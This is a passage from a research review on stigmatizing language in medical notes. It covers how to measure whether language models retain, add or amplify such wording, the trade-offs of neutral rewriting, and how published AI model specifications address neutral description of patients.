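The starting share doesn't affect this endpoint. If a clinic began with listed terms in half of its sections, the share would fall toward 32 percent. Each round closes about a quarter of the remaining gap.

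This example describes clinicians' edits, not a model's behavior, and its lexicon includes many harmless words. It also assumes that r and q stay constant, which is unlikely. Clinicians probably don't mind a term that survives one edit, so r would tend to rise in later rounds. Sections prone to lexicon terms would mostly gain one early, so q would tend to fall.

The same formula applies to a model's summaries, with r and q measured for that model. Suppose a model retained stigmatizing language in half of the texts that contained it and introduced it into 2 percent of the others. One round of summarizing would reduce the share of texts with stigmatizing language from 24.0 to 13.5 percent, and repeated rounds would bring it down to about 4 percent. The share would never reach zero, because the model would keep adding stigmatizing language to neutral texts.

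False alarms distort q most when stigmatizing language is uncommon. If a detector wrongly flags 5 percent of neutral summaries, a model that never adds stigmatizing language would appear to have a q of about 0.05, not far below the clinicians' 0.078.

Both rates record only whether a text contains stigmatizing language, so they miss changes in amount and strength. If "refused" becomes "resistant to treatment", the text counts as retained, although the wording is harsher. The rates also ignore length, and a short summary can have fewer stigmatizing remarks than its source but more per 1,000 words. A study should therefore report the number and density of remarks as well as r and q, and have raters judge how strong the remarks are.

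### Comparing a model's decisions with clinicians'

Researchers can measure the amplification of decisions in two steps. They first calculate a standardized decision shift for the model and another for clinicians on the same cases:

standardized shift = (average score after neutral text − average score after stigmatizing text) / standard deviation

They then divide the model's shift by the clinicians':

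amplification ratio = model's standardized shift / clinicians' standardized shift

A ratio of 2 means the wording affected the model twice as much. Standardizing lets researchers combine cases measured on different scales, such as painkiller doses and knee referrals.

The choice of standard deviation can change the result. Suppose stigmatizing wording lowers clinicians' and a model's treatment scores by 10 points each, but the standard deviation is 40 points for the clinicians and 20 for the model. Dividing each shift by that group's own standard deviation gives 0.25 for the clinicians and 0.5 for the model. The ratio of the model's shift to the clinicians' is then 2, although both scores fell by the same amount, because the model's answers vary less. For each case, researchers should divide both shifts by the same standard deviation, preferably that of clinicians who read the neutral text.

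The model and the clinicians must also read the same texts and choose from the same options. If the model read a note with 21 stigmatizing phrases and the clinicians read one with four, the ratio would partly reflect the difference between the notes. The options must match because they determine how a change of mind shows up. A doctor who can choose "examine the knee again" can express mild doubt without dropping the scan, whereas a model without that option has to keep the scan or drop it. Huang and colleagues tested no clinicians, so their results give only the numerator of the ratio.

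Recruiting clinicians is the most expensive part of such a study. If wording shifts their choices by a quarter of a standard deviation, slightly more than Sheth and colleagues found among medical students, a simple trial needs about 250 clinicians per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the clinicians' shift is close to zero, the ratio of the model's shift to theirs can be very large even when the model's shift is small. Researchers should therefore also report the difference between the two shifts, with its margin of error.

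### A full test

A single study could measure what happens to the wording, the facts and the decisions:

1. **Source notes.** Researchers select real notes with and without stigmatizing language, enough of each to estimate r and q. Clinicians write a neutral version of each stigmatizing note that states the same facts.
2. **Summaries.** The model summarizes every note several times, using the prompt that a hospital would use. Clinicians summarize some of the same notes for comparison.
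3. **Blind rating.** Clinicians and patients read the notes and summaries in random order without being told who or what wrote them. They mark doubt, blame and maligning, and rate how strong each instance is. The study reports kappa for each group of raters.
4. **Checklist of facts.** Before seeing any summaries, clinicians list the facts that the next doctor needs. They include facts that the source states in stigmatizing terms, such as a patient running out of oxycodone early. Other clinicians then record whether each summary kept, lost or changed each fact.
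5. **Decisions.** Each clinician is randomly assigned one version of a case, either a summary of the stigmatizing note or a summary of its neutral version, and chooses from fixed options. Two further groups read the original notes instead, to show whether summarizing changes the effect of the wording. The model gets the same texts and options in separate sessions.

The checklist takes a lot of work. In *DistillNote*, Boll, Boll and colleagues (2025) offer a way to check facts on a much larger scale. They trained three models to identify heart failure from full hospital admission notes, then from summaries of those notes. They scored each model by how often it ranked a patient with heart failure above one without it. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The shortest summaries averaged 87 words, compared with 412 for the full notes. With these summaries, two models scored 0.02 to 0.03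 lower than with the full notes, and the third fell from 0.94 to 0.87.

A separate AI rater had judged the shortest summaries the most factually reliable, although they were the least useful for this task. A good rating therefore doesn't guarantee that a summary contains enough information. Boll and colleagues' method detects lost information only if the loss affects the chosen diagnosis. It would probably not detect that a summary had left out a patient's difficulty getting to the pharmacy, so a study of stigmatizing language would still need the checklist.

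The results of the full test would have different practical consequences:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Low r, facts kept | The model replaces stigmatizing language with neutral description. |
| Low r, facts lost | The model removes stigmatizing language partly by leaving out what the next doctor needs. |
| High r, low q | The model mostly passes on what it receives, so cleaner source notes would help. |
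| High q | The model adds stigmatizing language, so cleaner source notes would not be enough. |
| Low r and q, but clinicians still decide differently | The summaries differ in emphasis or facts, or the raters missed some of the wording. |
| Amplification ratio clearly above 1 | Wording shifts the model's decisions more than clinicians'. |
| Amplification ratio near 1 | The model is about as susceptible as clinicians, and could repeat the same bias across many more patients. |
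| Amplification ratio between 0 and 1 | The model is less susceptible than clinicians, but wording still affects its advice. |

A model could do well on wording but badly on decisions. If it had low r and q, kept the facts, and had an amplification ratio of 2, a hospital might reasonably use it to summarize notes but not to recommend treatment.

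## What neutral rewriting keeps and what it loses

Any test of rewriting needs a neutral text that states the same facts as the stigmatizing one, and such a text is hard to write. Researchers have written pairs of these texts for experiments on clinicians and on models, but the two versions often differ in more than tone.

### Four kinds of change

Huang and colleagues published their four pairs of notes in full, and Wesevich and colleagues published the main passages that differ in their six pairs of handoffs. The table shows what can happen to a fact between the stigmatizing and neutral versions.

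| Change | Stigmatizing version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Same fact, different word | He "refused" a referral to a weight management clinic. | He "declined" it. |
| Fact altered | He "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early." | He "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed." |
| Fact dropped | Tapping a man's painful bunion doesn't hurt him if he is looking away. | No mention of tapping the bunion. |
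| Cause added | He "no-showed" for an appointment and was "poorly compliant" with a drug. | A hard journey by wheelchair made it difficult to get to the appointment and kept him from getting his refill. |

Replacing a word can be harmless, and sometimes the neutral text is more informative. The stigmatizing version describes a man with sickle cell disease as "in our ED frequently", while the neutral version gives "about 8–10 pain crises per year". Another man is "noncompliant with duloxetine", which could mean he skips doses, whereas the neutral version makes clear that he has stopped taking it.

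Other replacements seem equivalent but change the meaning. The man with sickle cell disease "refuses to wear his oxygen mask" in one version and is "not tolerating" it in the other. Clinicians usually write "not tolerating" when a patient has tried something and can't bear it. In *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes*, participants recommended "did not tolerate" as a judgment-free phrase and wanted clinicians to avoid "refuses". But "refuses" is unfair if the man pulled the mask off because he felt he was suffocating, and "not tolerating" is inaccurate if he never let the nurse put it on.

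Some changes are larger than the one about oxycodone. In the stigmatizing fibromyalgia note, the man "refuses to try an exercise program unless he can get pregabalin" or another drug. In the neutral note, he is eager to try the drug so that he can exercise. The neutral note leaves out his refusal to exercise without medication, which a doctor planning his treatment would want to know about.

Removing a doubting verb can also change the factual meaning. Changing "claims to have remained abstinent" to "has remained abstinent" presents the patient's own account of his drinking as established fact. A transplant team would want to know whether anyone had confirmed it with a test. "He reports 18 months of abstinence" would have kept the source without the suspicion, at least if the doctor attributes other patients' statements the same way.

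The neutral handoffs lose more. A 72-year-old woman with diabetes halved her dose because she was having falls and suspected low blood sugar, but she never measured it. In the neutral version, she halved it "after experiencing hypoglycemic symptoms". This leaves out the falls and presents her guess as a finding, although another line still mentions that she had stopped checking her glucose. For a child who was growing very poorly, the neutral version omits the mother's remark, "I'm afraid of overfeeding my baby," which may be the best clue to why the child was getting too little food.

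Even a comment on mood can be clinically useful. In the stigmatizing cirrhosis note, the man is "fatigued and irritable" and "uncooperative with neuro exam". In the neutral one, he is only fatigued and "defers" the exam. Irritability can be an early sign of hepatic encephalopathy, in which a failing liver lets toxins reach the brain. The neutral wording is kinder but makes the condition easier to miss.

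Both versions of the sickle cell note mention that the man has to wheel himself three blocks from the bus stop, but only the neutral one connects this with the missed appointment and refill. It also attributes his dehydration to the heat, whereas in the other version he "got himself dehydrated". Huang and colleagues wrote the neutral notes first and removed these causes when they inserted the stigmatizing phrases. But anyone who rewrites a real note has only the stigmatizing version and can't recover a cause that it lacks.

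Researchers don't fully agree on which words are neutral. *When Words Shape Care* (Konnayil, Varanasi and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that taught medical students to recognize biased language. The paper lists "believes" beside "claims" as a word that signals doubt about a patient's experience, but Huang and colleagues use "believes" in three of their four neutral notes.

### Did only the wording differ?

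Huang and colleagues attribute any difference in the models' answers to language alone, because objective details such as vital signs and laboratory results stayed identical. The vital signs and laboratory results are the same, but a note also reports what the patient did and why, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

In the knee case, at least five of the 21 stigmatizing phrases change what the reader learns. In the stigmatizing note, the man "failed to follow through" with the weight loss program, but in the neutral note he never enrolled in it. The neutral version also records that he had no time for the exercise class, could not wear the knee brace and did not think he needed the sleep study. It lists discomfort, rather than "poor effort", as what limited the test of how far his knee could move. A strict reader would find more differences, since the neutral note also leaves out that he is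 angry.

Four of these five phrases are among the seven that blame him, which weakens the finding that blame lowered attitude scores the most, because the neutral note gave models better excuses for the man as well as politer language. The finding that doubt had the largest effect on treatment is better supported, since six of the seven doubt phrases in this case leave the events unchanged. But it compares "he claims" with a flat statement. A version with "he says" would show how much of the effect comes from suspicion and how much from attributing the statement to him at all.

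Huang and colleagues' experiment tests a mixture of wording and information, even if leaving out the obstacles a patient faced is part of how they define blame. That definition is reasonable, because a note that records a missed appointment but not the wheelchair journey is unfair however politely a doctor words it. But a hospital that only replaced the harsh words in its notes would probably benefit less than the gap between the two versions suggests.

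The dropped facts may also have affected the handoff experiment. The biased recordings were longer, partly because they contained details the neutral ones lacked. Listeners to the neutral versions had less to remember, which could explain some of their better recall after the cases involving blame.

### More reasoning, or a rewrite first

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies on whichever model had shifted most in each condition.

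One remedy was to set the model's reasoning to high or maximum before it chose a treatment. This reduced the shift, but scores still fell as the number of stigmatizing phrases rose. Reasoning helped much less when the notes contained the most stigmatizing language, and it lost nearly all its benefit for Gemini on the cirrhosis case.

The other remedy was to have the model rewrite the note in neutral language and then make its decision from the rewritten version. The same model did both jobs, because the researchers thought it impractical for a hospital to run a separate model as a filter. The prompt defined doubt, blame and maligning and made three demands:

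- Remove stigmatizing language by paraphrasing it.
- Keep every clinically relevant fact. The model could rephrase an important fact that the note expressed in a stigmatizing way, but not delete it.
- Add nothing. Every word of the output had to correspond to a fact in the original.

Rewriting first worked less well than reasoning, and neither improved the attitude scores much. Huang and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty explicitly identifying stigmatizing language, but that it still affects their decisions.

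There are three possible explanations. The models may have missed the stigmatizing language, detected it but rewritten it badly, or rewritten it well, in which case the remaining facts still counted against the patient.

The three demands make this last explanation plausible. A model that met them all could rewrite "no-showed for his last PCP appointment and has been poorly compliant with hydroxyurea" to say that he did not attend his last appointment and has not taken hydroxyurea consistently. It could not add that the journey made the appointment hard to get to, because the source doesn't connect the two. It would also have to keep the fact that he often runs out of oxycodone early. Even a perfect rewrite would therefore portray him less favorably than the neutral note used as the benchmark.

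To help separate these explanations, clinicians could rewrite each stigmatizing note under the same three demands, and the model could then make its decision from their version. Suppose the model's treatment score is 80 after the original neutral note, 65 after its own rewrite and 72 after the clinicians' rewrite. Of the 15-point drop, 7 points would come from the model's poorer rewriting and 8 from facts and causes that no accurate rewrite could change. Someone would have to read the model's rewrites to find out whether the 7 points reflect missed phrases or bad replacements.

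### Detecting a slant and undoing it

Experiments on other kinds of text show that detecting biased language and rewriting it are separate skills. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which tells editors to avoid judgmental language and not to state opinions as facts. The models classified sentences as biased or neutral, using sentences that editors had flagged as biased and the editors' corrected versions. The best combination of model and prompt was right 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

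Wrong answers often came from focusing on single words. For example, GPT-4 flagged a sentence as biased when the writer was only reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. A model could make the same mistake with a note that quotes a patient's harsh words about himself.

GPT-4 did better when the researchers told it that a sentence was biased and asked for a rewrite. It removed 79 percent of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but these made up only 37 percent of its deletions. It changed about 14 words per sentence, compared with the editors' four, and it added more words than it deleted, whereas the editors mostly deleted. With the simpler of two prompts, telling it to change only what was necessary raised the share of its deletions that matched the editors' from 37 to 47 percent, but lowered the share of the editors' deletions that it matched from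 77 to 67 percent.

Despite the model's extra changes, most of the 147 readers recruited online preferred its version to the editor's. They chose it as the more neutral one about 70 percent of the time and also found it more fluent. Readers' approval is therefore a poor test of a rewritten medical note, because people may like a smooth, courteous note when they can't check what it left out.

What counts as neutral also depends on the setting. In one test sentence, a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions, and one of the model's rewrites changed this to "claims to treat". The doubt is appropriate in an encyclopedia, which shouldn't vouch for herbal medicine. But "claims" is a textbook example of stigmatizing language when it is used about a patient.

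These models are more than two years old, and newer ones should detect bias better. Liu's *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) suggests that better detection may not be enough. A model made recorded changes to 60 news articles while keeping their facts. It inserted loaded words, changed who was the subject of a sentence, or reordered the information. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-Plus and Kimi-K2.6 then had to identify the type of slant in each article and rewrite the article neutrally.

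The models undid only 4 to 7 percent of the recorded changes. Even when they correctly identified both the kind of slant and its direction, they undid only 7.1 percent, compared with 4.9 percent otherwise. More reasoning made little consistent difference. The models had the most trouble restoring the order of information, which they did only 1 to 4 percent of the time. This could matter for clinical notes, where a summary can make a patient seem to blame simply by starting with the treatments he turned down.

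Strict scoring may partly explain why the rate was so low even for loaded words. The rewrites did not have to match the original wording, but replacing a loaded adjective with a slightly milder one might have earned no credit. The models also had to rely on their own diagnosis of the article, which was usually wrong, whereas GPT-4 in the Wikipedia test was told that each sentence was biased. The 79 percent and 7 percent results therefore conflict less than they appear to. Still, Liu shows that a model can name a slant correctly and leave most of it in place.

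### Better compliance at the cost of content

Detailed rules can make rewriting more thorough. Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, had two models rewrite 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had disputed. They split the neutrality policy into more than 100 small rules and gave the models no rules, all of them, or only those that applied to the sentence. A language model then judged whether each rewrite had fixed the problem and scored from 1 to 5 how well it preserved the content.

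| Rules given | DeepSeek-V4: fixed | DeepSeek-V4: content kept | Qwen3: fixed | Qwen3: content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 4.70 | 6.5% | 4.94 |
| All | 63.5% | 4.24 | 62.6% | 3.99 |
| Only those that apply | 68.2% | 4.13 | 64.5% | 3.70 |

As the models fixed more sentences, they kept less of the content. Qwen3 had a near-perfect content score without rules because it changed almost nothing. Some of the decline is harmless, because deleting an unsupported opinion may count as lost content. But the pattern is a good reason to report both the fix rate and the content score, since a model could do well on the first by deleting too much or on the second by changing too little.

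An older experiment shows the same conflict in text about drug use. Bouzoubaa, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2024), in *Words Matter: Reducing Stigma in Online Conversations about Substance Use*, had GPT-4 and Llama 3 rewrite Reddit posts that stigmatized people who use drugs. Each model wrote three versions of a post, one from a basic instruction alone, one with an explanation of the stigma in the post, and one with that explanation plus details of the poster's style. Five reviewers compared the six versions of 110 posts.

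They most often judged GPT-4 with the bare instruction best at removing stigma (40 posts), but judged it most faithful to the original for only two. They judged GPT-4 with the explanation and style details most faithful for 49 posts and best at removing stigma for 18. One post called decriminalizing drugs a "dangerous and dumb idea". With only the bare instruction, GPT-4 changed this to a "complex and controversial topic" that deserves thoughtful discussion, which removed the author's opinion along with the insult.

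Even the rewrite that the researchers present as a success makes a warning vaguer. The original author warns that people who start using drugs "usually end up dead". In the rewrite, "the outcomes are often heartbreaking". In a forum post, this changes the tone. If a doctor's note about overdose risk became equally vague, the next doctor could miss the danger.

### Kind additions to medical notes

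Rewriting can also add content to medical notes. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 63 psychiatric notes from a German hospital to make them easier for patients to read. They instructed the model to use empathetic language and include only information and judgments stated explicitly in the original.

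Three psychiatrists compared the original notes with the rewrites. They found no omissions, but the rewrites had 39 percent more words, and some of the added text was invented. In a sample of 20 rewrites, 19 contained speculation. One original recorded that a patient had forgotten an appointment and apologized, and that the patient's family doctor was going on vacation. In the rewrite, the patient "expressed regret", and the vacation "may impact their ongoing care". These additions are friendly and plausible, so they are easy to overlook.

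Other changes affected safety. The rewrite replaced "no suicidality" with a statement that the patient did not express suicidal thoughts. "Suicidality" also covers intentions and behavior, so the rewrite reports a narrower assessment than the psychiatrist recorded.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the psychiatrists agreed only moderately on what counted as an error, so 19 in 20 isn't a good estimate for current systems. The request for empathy probably also caused some of the additions. A model asked only to replace stigmatizing phrases would probably add less. In an earlier test, *Generative artificial intelligence writing open notes*, ChatGPT rewrote three invented notes in more empathetic language. Its versions were also longer and usually preserved the medical content.

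Newer models still tend to change more than people do. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares people's revisions of their own essays with GPT-5-mini's revisions based on the same expert feedback. The model's versions moved further from the originals in meaning, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, and they all moved in a similar direction. The measure of meaning may also have reflected changes in style, but a hospital shouldn't assume that an instruction to "change as little as possible" will protect the facts in a note.

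### Rewriting "noncompliant with diuretics"

One phrase from the cirrhosis case shows what a careful rewrite can and can't do. The man's legs are badly swollen, and the stigmatizing note describes him as "intermittently noncompliant with his diuretics" (drugs that help the body get rid of excess fluid) because of "trouble" getting to the pharmacy.

The source gives a reason here, so a rewrite can keep it: "He has taken his diuretics inconsistently. He reports difficulty getting to the pharmacy." This removes the blame and the scare quotes but replaces "intermittently" with "inconsistently", so the next doctor still knows that he takes the drugs some of the time. The doctor can also act on the reason, for example by arranging delivery. Patients who took part in *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* wanted explanations of this kind. Their example was a man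 who misses his insulin most days because he can't refrigerate it at work.

Now suppose that the note contains only "noncompliant with diuretics". The writer might have meant that the man skips doses, has stopped the drugs altogether or never collected them. A rewrite can't be more specific than its source, and most of the tempting alternatives make something up or leave something out:

| Rewrite | Problem |
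|---|---|
| "He has been unable to take his diuretics." | Invents an obstacle. |
| "He has chosen not to take his diuretics." | Invents a decision. |
| "He has missed some doses of his diuretics." | Guesses at how much he missed. |
| "He has been prescribed diuretics." | Hides the problem. |
| "He has not taken his diuretics as prescribed. Reason not documented." | None of these, though it tells the next doctor little. |

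The fourth version could do the most harm. A doctor who believes the man takes all his pills will think they aren't working and may raise the dose. If the man then starts taking them as prescribed, the higher dose could dehydrate him and damage his kidneys.

The last of the five versions is the best. Its words "reason not documented" have no equivalent in the source, so they would violate a strict reading of Huang and colleagues' third demand. But they add no information about the patient, and they remind the next clinician to ask about the reason.

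Wilfand and Grubbs suggest a classroom exercise in which medical students read a note about a "noncompliant" patient who declines to go into the hospital, then spend ten minutes writing about the encounter from his point of view. They might imagine family obligations, fear of the bill or bad past experiences of medical care. The exercise can teach future doctors that a patient may have reasons they haven't heard. But imagined reasons don't belong in a record, because they could stop the next doctor from asking for the real one.

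### Keeping a clinician's doubts on record

Sometimes doubt is worth recording. The man with sickle cell disease "reportedly takes" 100 milligrams of OxyContin, a strong opioid, twice a day. Huang and colleagues count "reportedly" as a marker of doubt and state the dose as a fact in the neutral version. People who regularly take opioids can tolerate doses that would stop another person's breathing, so a doctor who bases the hospital dose on an unconfirmed home dose could give too much.

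A doctor's doubts can also help with a diagnosis. One handoff describes a 14-year-old who may have anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction. In the biased version, the doctor thinks it may be something else, partly because the boy is "a pretty darn anxious kid". The neutral version is just "Assess for anaphylaxis." The boy's usual anxiety is relevant because panic can also cause a tight chest, but mentioning it is risky because a tired colleague might dismiss a real reaction as nerves.

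Clinicians also have legal reasons to explain their doubts. Wilfand and Grubbs point out that charts are legal documents and are used to justify medical decisions. If a doctor decides against a stronger painkiller because the patient's account doesn't fit the examination, the doctor should record that reason. Too much policing of language could discourage such explanations. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* warns that clinicians might leave out relevant details to keep software from flagging their notes.

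Clinicians can record what they saw instead of a verdict on the patient. Neither version of the handoff about the man with bunions does this well. In the biased version, the doctor reports that tapping the bunion doesn't hurt while the man is looking away, but also laughs at the complaint and tells the listener to do nothing about it. In the neutral version, the doctor says, "I don't expect bunions to be that painful", which keeps the doubt but leaves out the observation behind it.

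A better handoff would include both the patient's report and the doctor's reasons for doubting it: "He reports 10 out of 10 pain from his bunions. Tapping them did not hurt while he was looking away. I don't expect bunions to be that painful, and it doesn't look like gout." The listener can then repeat the test, look for another cause, or disagree with the doctor's interpretation, since distraction can reduce real pain. The listener can't examine or dispute a label like "drug-seeking" in the same way.

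Observations can still be unfair. The girlfriend's shoes on the bed were an observation, and a doctor who records every inconsistency for some patients but not for others can stigmatize without using loaded words. Some doubts also rest on an impression that a doctor can't easily put into words. In that case, writing "I am not sure what is causing this pain" is more honest than searching for a detail that makes the patient look unreliable.

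A model rewriting old notes often has no recorded observation to put in place of a stigmatizing label. If a doctor wrote only "drug-seeking", deleting the label removes a warning that may have had a basis. A milder paraphrase, such as "asked for more pain medication", is a guess about what the doctor saw. The model could write that a previous clinician recorded a concern about drug-seeking without giving a reason. This is accurate, and a careful reader would discount it, but it also repeats the accusation to someone new. Only the patient or the doctor who wrote the label could supply the missing details.

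## Rules that ask models for neutral description

When a model summarizes a chart and finds the patient described as "drug-seeking" in an old note, without explanation, it has to repeat the term, soften it or leave it out. Its developer can decide in advance which it should do. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a specification of how their models should behave and use it in training. The patient usually isn't the one using the model, so a specification has to protect the people a model describes as well as the people it talks to.

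### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI (2025) calls its specification the Model Spec and gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule. Users can override a "user" rule, and so can developers (here, the hospital or software company that builds a product on the model), but only by explicit instruction. "Guidelines", such as those on tone, can give way to hints from the context. Several rules in the version of October 27, 2025 bear on how a model describes patients:

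| Rule | Level | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | User | On sensitive topics, avoid subjective terms, except in quotations or when citing a source |
| Honesty | User | Don't mislead anyone, including by deliberately withholding information that matters |
| No overstepping | User | When transforming a text, change only what the user asked to change |
| No abuse | User | No gratuitous negativity toward individuals |
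| Mental health conversations | User | No "judgment, stigmatization, or dismissiveness" |
| Fairness | Root | Ignore irrelevant details and treat similar cases alike |

The rule that mentions stigmatization is about supporting a user who wants to talk about mental health. The rule against abuse also protects third parties. In one of its examples, a user complains that a coworker types slowly, and OpenAI counts a sarcastic reply about the coworker as a violation. But a word like "noncompliant" is too polite to count as abuse.

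The objectivity rule comes closest to a request for neutral description. It should discourage a model from calling a patient "demanding" on its own initiative. It is less clear whether the rule would discourage "noncompliant", which many clinicians would consider a plain description. The exception could also allow a summary to repeat almost anything if it cites its source.

The levels of authority also leave room for argument. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone may follow the context but that objectivity should change only when someone explicitly asks. A model may therefore copy the word "addict" from a user if the choice is a matter of tone, but if it is a matter of objectivity, someone would have to ask for the word explicitly.

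The rule against overstepping favors keeping the source's wording. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks a model to add labels to some computer code and return only the code. The code contains a bug, and the correct response leaves it in. If a person makes the same request in a chat, the model still leaves the bug in but mentions it. By analogy, a model translating a note should keep "noncompliant", and in a chat it could add that the word may be unfair. If software inserts the translation straight into a record, there would be no such warning.

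Elsewhere in the Model Spec, OpenAI counts summarizing as a way of transforming text. But every summary changes its source, so a rule against unrequested changes can't determine which of the source's words a summary should keep.

The fairness rule may be the most demanding. In OpenAI's example, a model has to give the same proof the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria. By that logic, it should recommend the same care when two notes report the same facts in different words. Under a related rule against sycophancy, the facts in an answer must not depend on how the user phrased the question. A developer could object that the word "claims" in a note is relevant because it conveys the doctor's doubt, but that objection is much weaker for a choice between "refused" and "declined".

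OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and again in August 2026. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mainly concern teenagers, false or unsupported premises, and how models describe their own abilities. None of these changes is about neutral wording, though both updates included small edits that the notes don't describe. The guidance on unsupported premises could conceivably help when a nurse asks for a handover note on a patient who is "drug-seeking again".

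### Anthropic's preference for judgment

Anthropic, by contrast, generally prefers good judgment to strict rules for guiding its model Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but notes that they can't anticipate every situation. It considers rules most appropriate where mistakes would have severe consequences, where judgment may not be reliable enough, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment.

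Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of standalone principles. *Claude's new constitution* explains that models need to understand the reasons for a rule to act well in new situations. Askell and colleagues also worry that a narrow rule can teach a broader lesson that nobody intended. A model that must always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. A ban on the word "addict" could conceivably teach a model to avoid criticism rather than to be fair to patients.

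The two companies largely agree on editing. Askell and colleagues write that someone who asks for a smoother essay probably doesn't want changes to its content. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them.

They also distinguish the people whose instructions Claude should follow from third parties, whose interests it should still consider. A doctor who requests a summary is in the first group. The patient is most naturally a third party, so Claude should consider how the summary portrays him, even though he can't tell it what to write. This is a reason to care about the wording, but it doesn't determine whether Claude should write "noncompliant".

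Medical records seem a good candidate for a firmer rule under Anthropic's own criteria. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, which included a Claude model, a single stigmatizing sentence shifted treatment choices, so judgment alone may not be reliable enough. Hospitals also need to know in advance how their software will handle clinicians' words.

### Should a summary repeat the source?

A faithful summary can pass on stigmatizing language, and a neutral one can hide it. There are good arguments on both sides.

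Suppose three doctors have called a man with sickle cell disease "drug-seeking", and a model's summary says only that he "requests pain medication". The neutral wording protects him if the next doctor is prejudiced. But she also doesn't learn that colleagues were suspicious, perhaps with reason, or that he may have received too little pain relief because of the label. A sympathetic doctor who knew about the label could review his treatment.

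Other readers need the harsh words even more. When a patient complains of mistreatment, the wording of the notes may be part of the evidence. A hospital checking whether staff write differently about Black patients also needs the original wording. If software removed stigmatizing language from the notes before the hospital measured it, the measured rate would fall even if staff treated patients no differently.

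One argument for neutral wording is that summaries have limited space. When a model reduces 3,000 words to 330, an unexplained suspicion should be a low priority. Repeating the suspicion can also change its meaning. "Noncompliant" is one doctor's opinion on one day when it appears in a signed note, but it looks like an established fact in an unsigned summary. Because clinicians copy old notes, three notes that use the word may contain only one opinion. A model that then writes "repeatedly described as noncompliant" makes the case against the patient look stronger than it is.

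A summary can avoid much of the conflict between fidelity and neutrality by stating whose judgment it reports. "Dr. Lee wrote on March 3 that he was drug-seeking and gave no reason" is both more faithful and fairer than "drug-seeking" alone. The two aims still conflict over whether to include such a judgment at all, and that decision should depend on the task. An extract for a lawyer or a complaints investigator should keep every word. A routine handover can leave out wording that only conveys dislike, such as "grouchy", but should keep a concern that might affect treatment.

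A summary leaves the original notes in the record, so a reader with time and access can still check them. A model that silently rewrites the stored notes removes that possibility and makes doctors appear to have signed words they never wrote. The case against silent rewriting is therefore much stronger for stored notes than for summaries, though a doctor who reads only the summary may not notice the difference.

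### Three kinds of rule

A developer or hospital could give a model a list of banned words, a general principle or a procedure. Language guides for people, such as the one from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, often include lists. A principle might read, "Describe patients neutrally and keep the facts that matter for their care." A procedure for summarizing records could have these steps:

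1. State what the record says happened, without words that only add suspicion, blame or dislike.
2. If the reader needs a clinician's judgment, name its author and date.
3. If the record gives no reason for what a patient did, or for a judgment about him, write that it gives none.
4. Leave quotations unchanged and say who is speaking.
5. Link each statement to the original note.

The table applies all three rules to four cases. The outputs are invented, and a model could follow the principle in many other ways.

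| Case | Banned words | General principle | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart summary: a man "refused" a weight management referral | "He declined a referral." | "He prefers to manage his weight himself." | "He declined a referral (March 3). No reason recorded." |
| Direct quotation: "I was drunk when I fell" | "I was intoxicated when I fell" | The quotation, or a paraphrase | The quotation, with speaker and date |
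| A patient calls himself an alcoholic | "He has alcohol use disorder." | "He has a history of alcohol problems." | "He describes himself as an alcoholic." |
| A note contains only "noncompliant" | "He is nonadherent." | "He has had difficulty following his treatment." | "Dr. Lee called him 'noncompliant' on March 3 without giving details." |

In the chart summary, the list works well for the single word but doesn't address emphasis. A summary of the man with knee pain could still begin with his weight and everything he has turned down. The principle covers emphasis, but a model may not apply it reliably. In Liu's experiment with news articles, models rarely restored the original order of information even when they detected a slant. The procedure fixes emphasis only if it also specifies what comes first, such as the patient's complaint and the findings.

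A list of banned words needs an exception for quotations, or the model will misquote people. But an exception for anything in quotation marks also lets scare quotes through. If a note says that a woman takes albuterol for "chronic bronchitis", a program can't tell from the punctuation whether the doctor is quoting her or doubting her. OpenAI's exception for direct quotations could leave the same gap. The fourth step of the procedure narrows this gap by exempting only quotations with an identified speaker. If the note doesn't identify one, the model should drop the quotation marks or report that the note used them without explanation.

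Replacing a stigmatizing word can add a claim that the source didn't make. Suppose a man calls himself an alcoholic and a model writes that he has alcohol use disorder. That term is a diagnosis with formal criteria, and a doctor may never have checked whether he meets them. "He describes himself as an alcoholic" avoids this problem and keeps his own word, but the next clinician or model could shorten it to "alcoholic" and lose the attribution.

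The note that contains only "noncompliant" is the hardest case, because no rewrite can supply the missing details. "Nonadherent" is equally vague, and "difficulty" implies an obstacle that the note doesn't mention. OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty supports saying that the details are missing, because it ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, even a hedged one. The procedure does repeat the stigmatizing word, which is a real drawback, but it also shows the next doctor that the note gives no details to support the word, so the doctor can ask the patient how he takes his medicines.

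Attributing each judgment to its author makes a summary longer. If a 330-word summary reports ten judgments, adding a four-word attribution such as "(Dr. Lee, March 3)" to each makes it 12 percent longer. Software could put the name and date in a link, but busy readers might not open it. Each new summary should cite the original author and date, not the previous summary, so that copies of one remark don't look like separate opinions.

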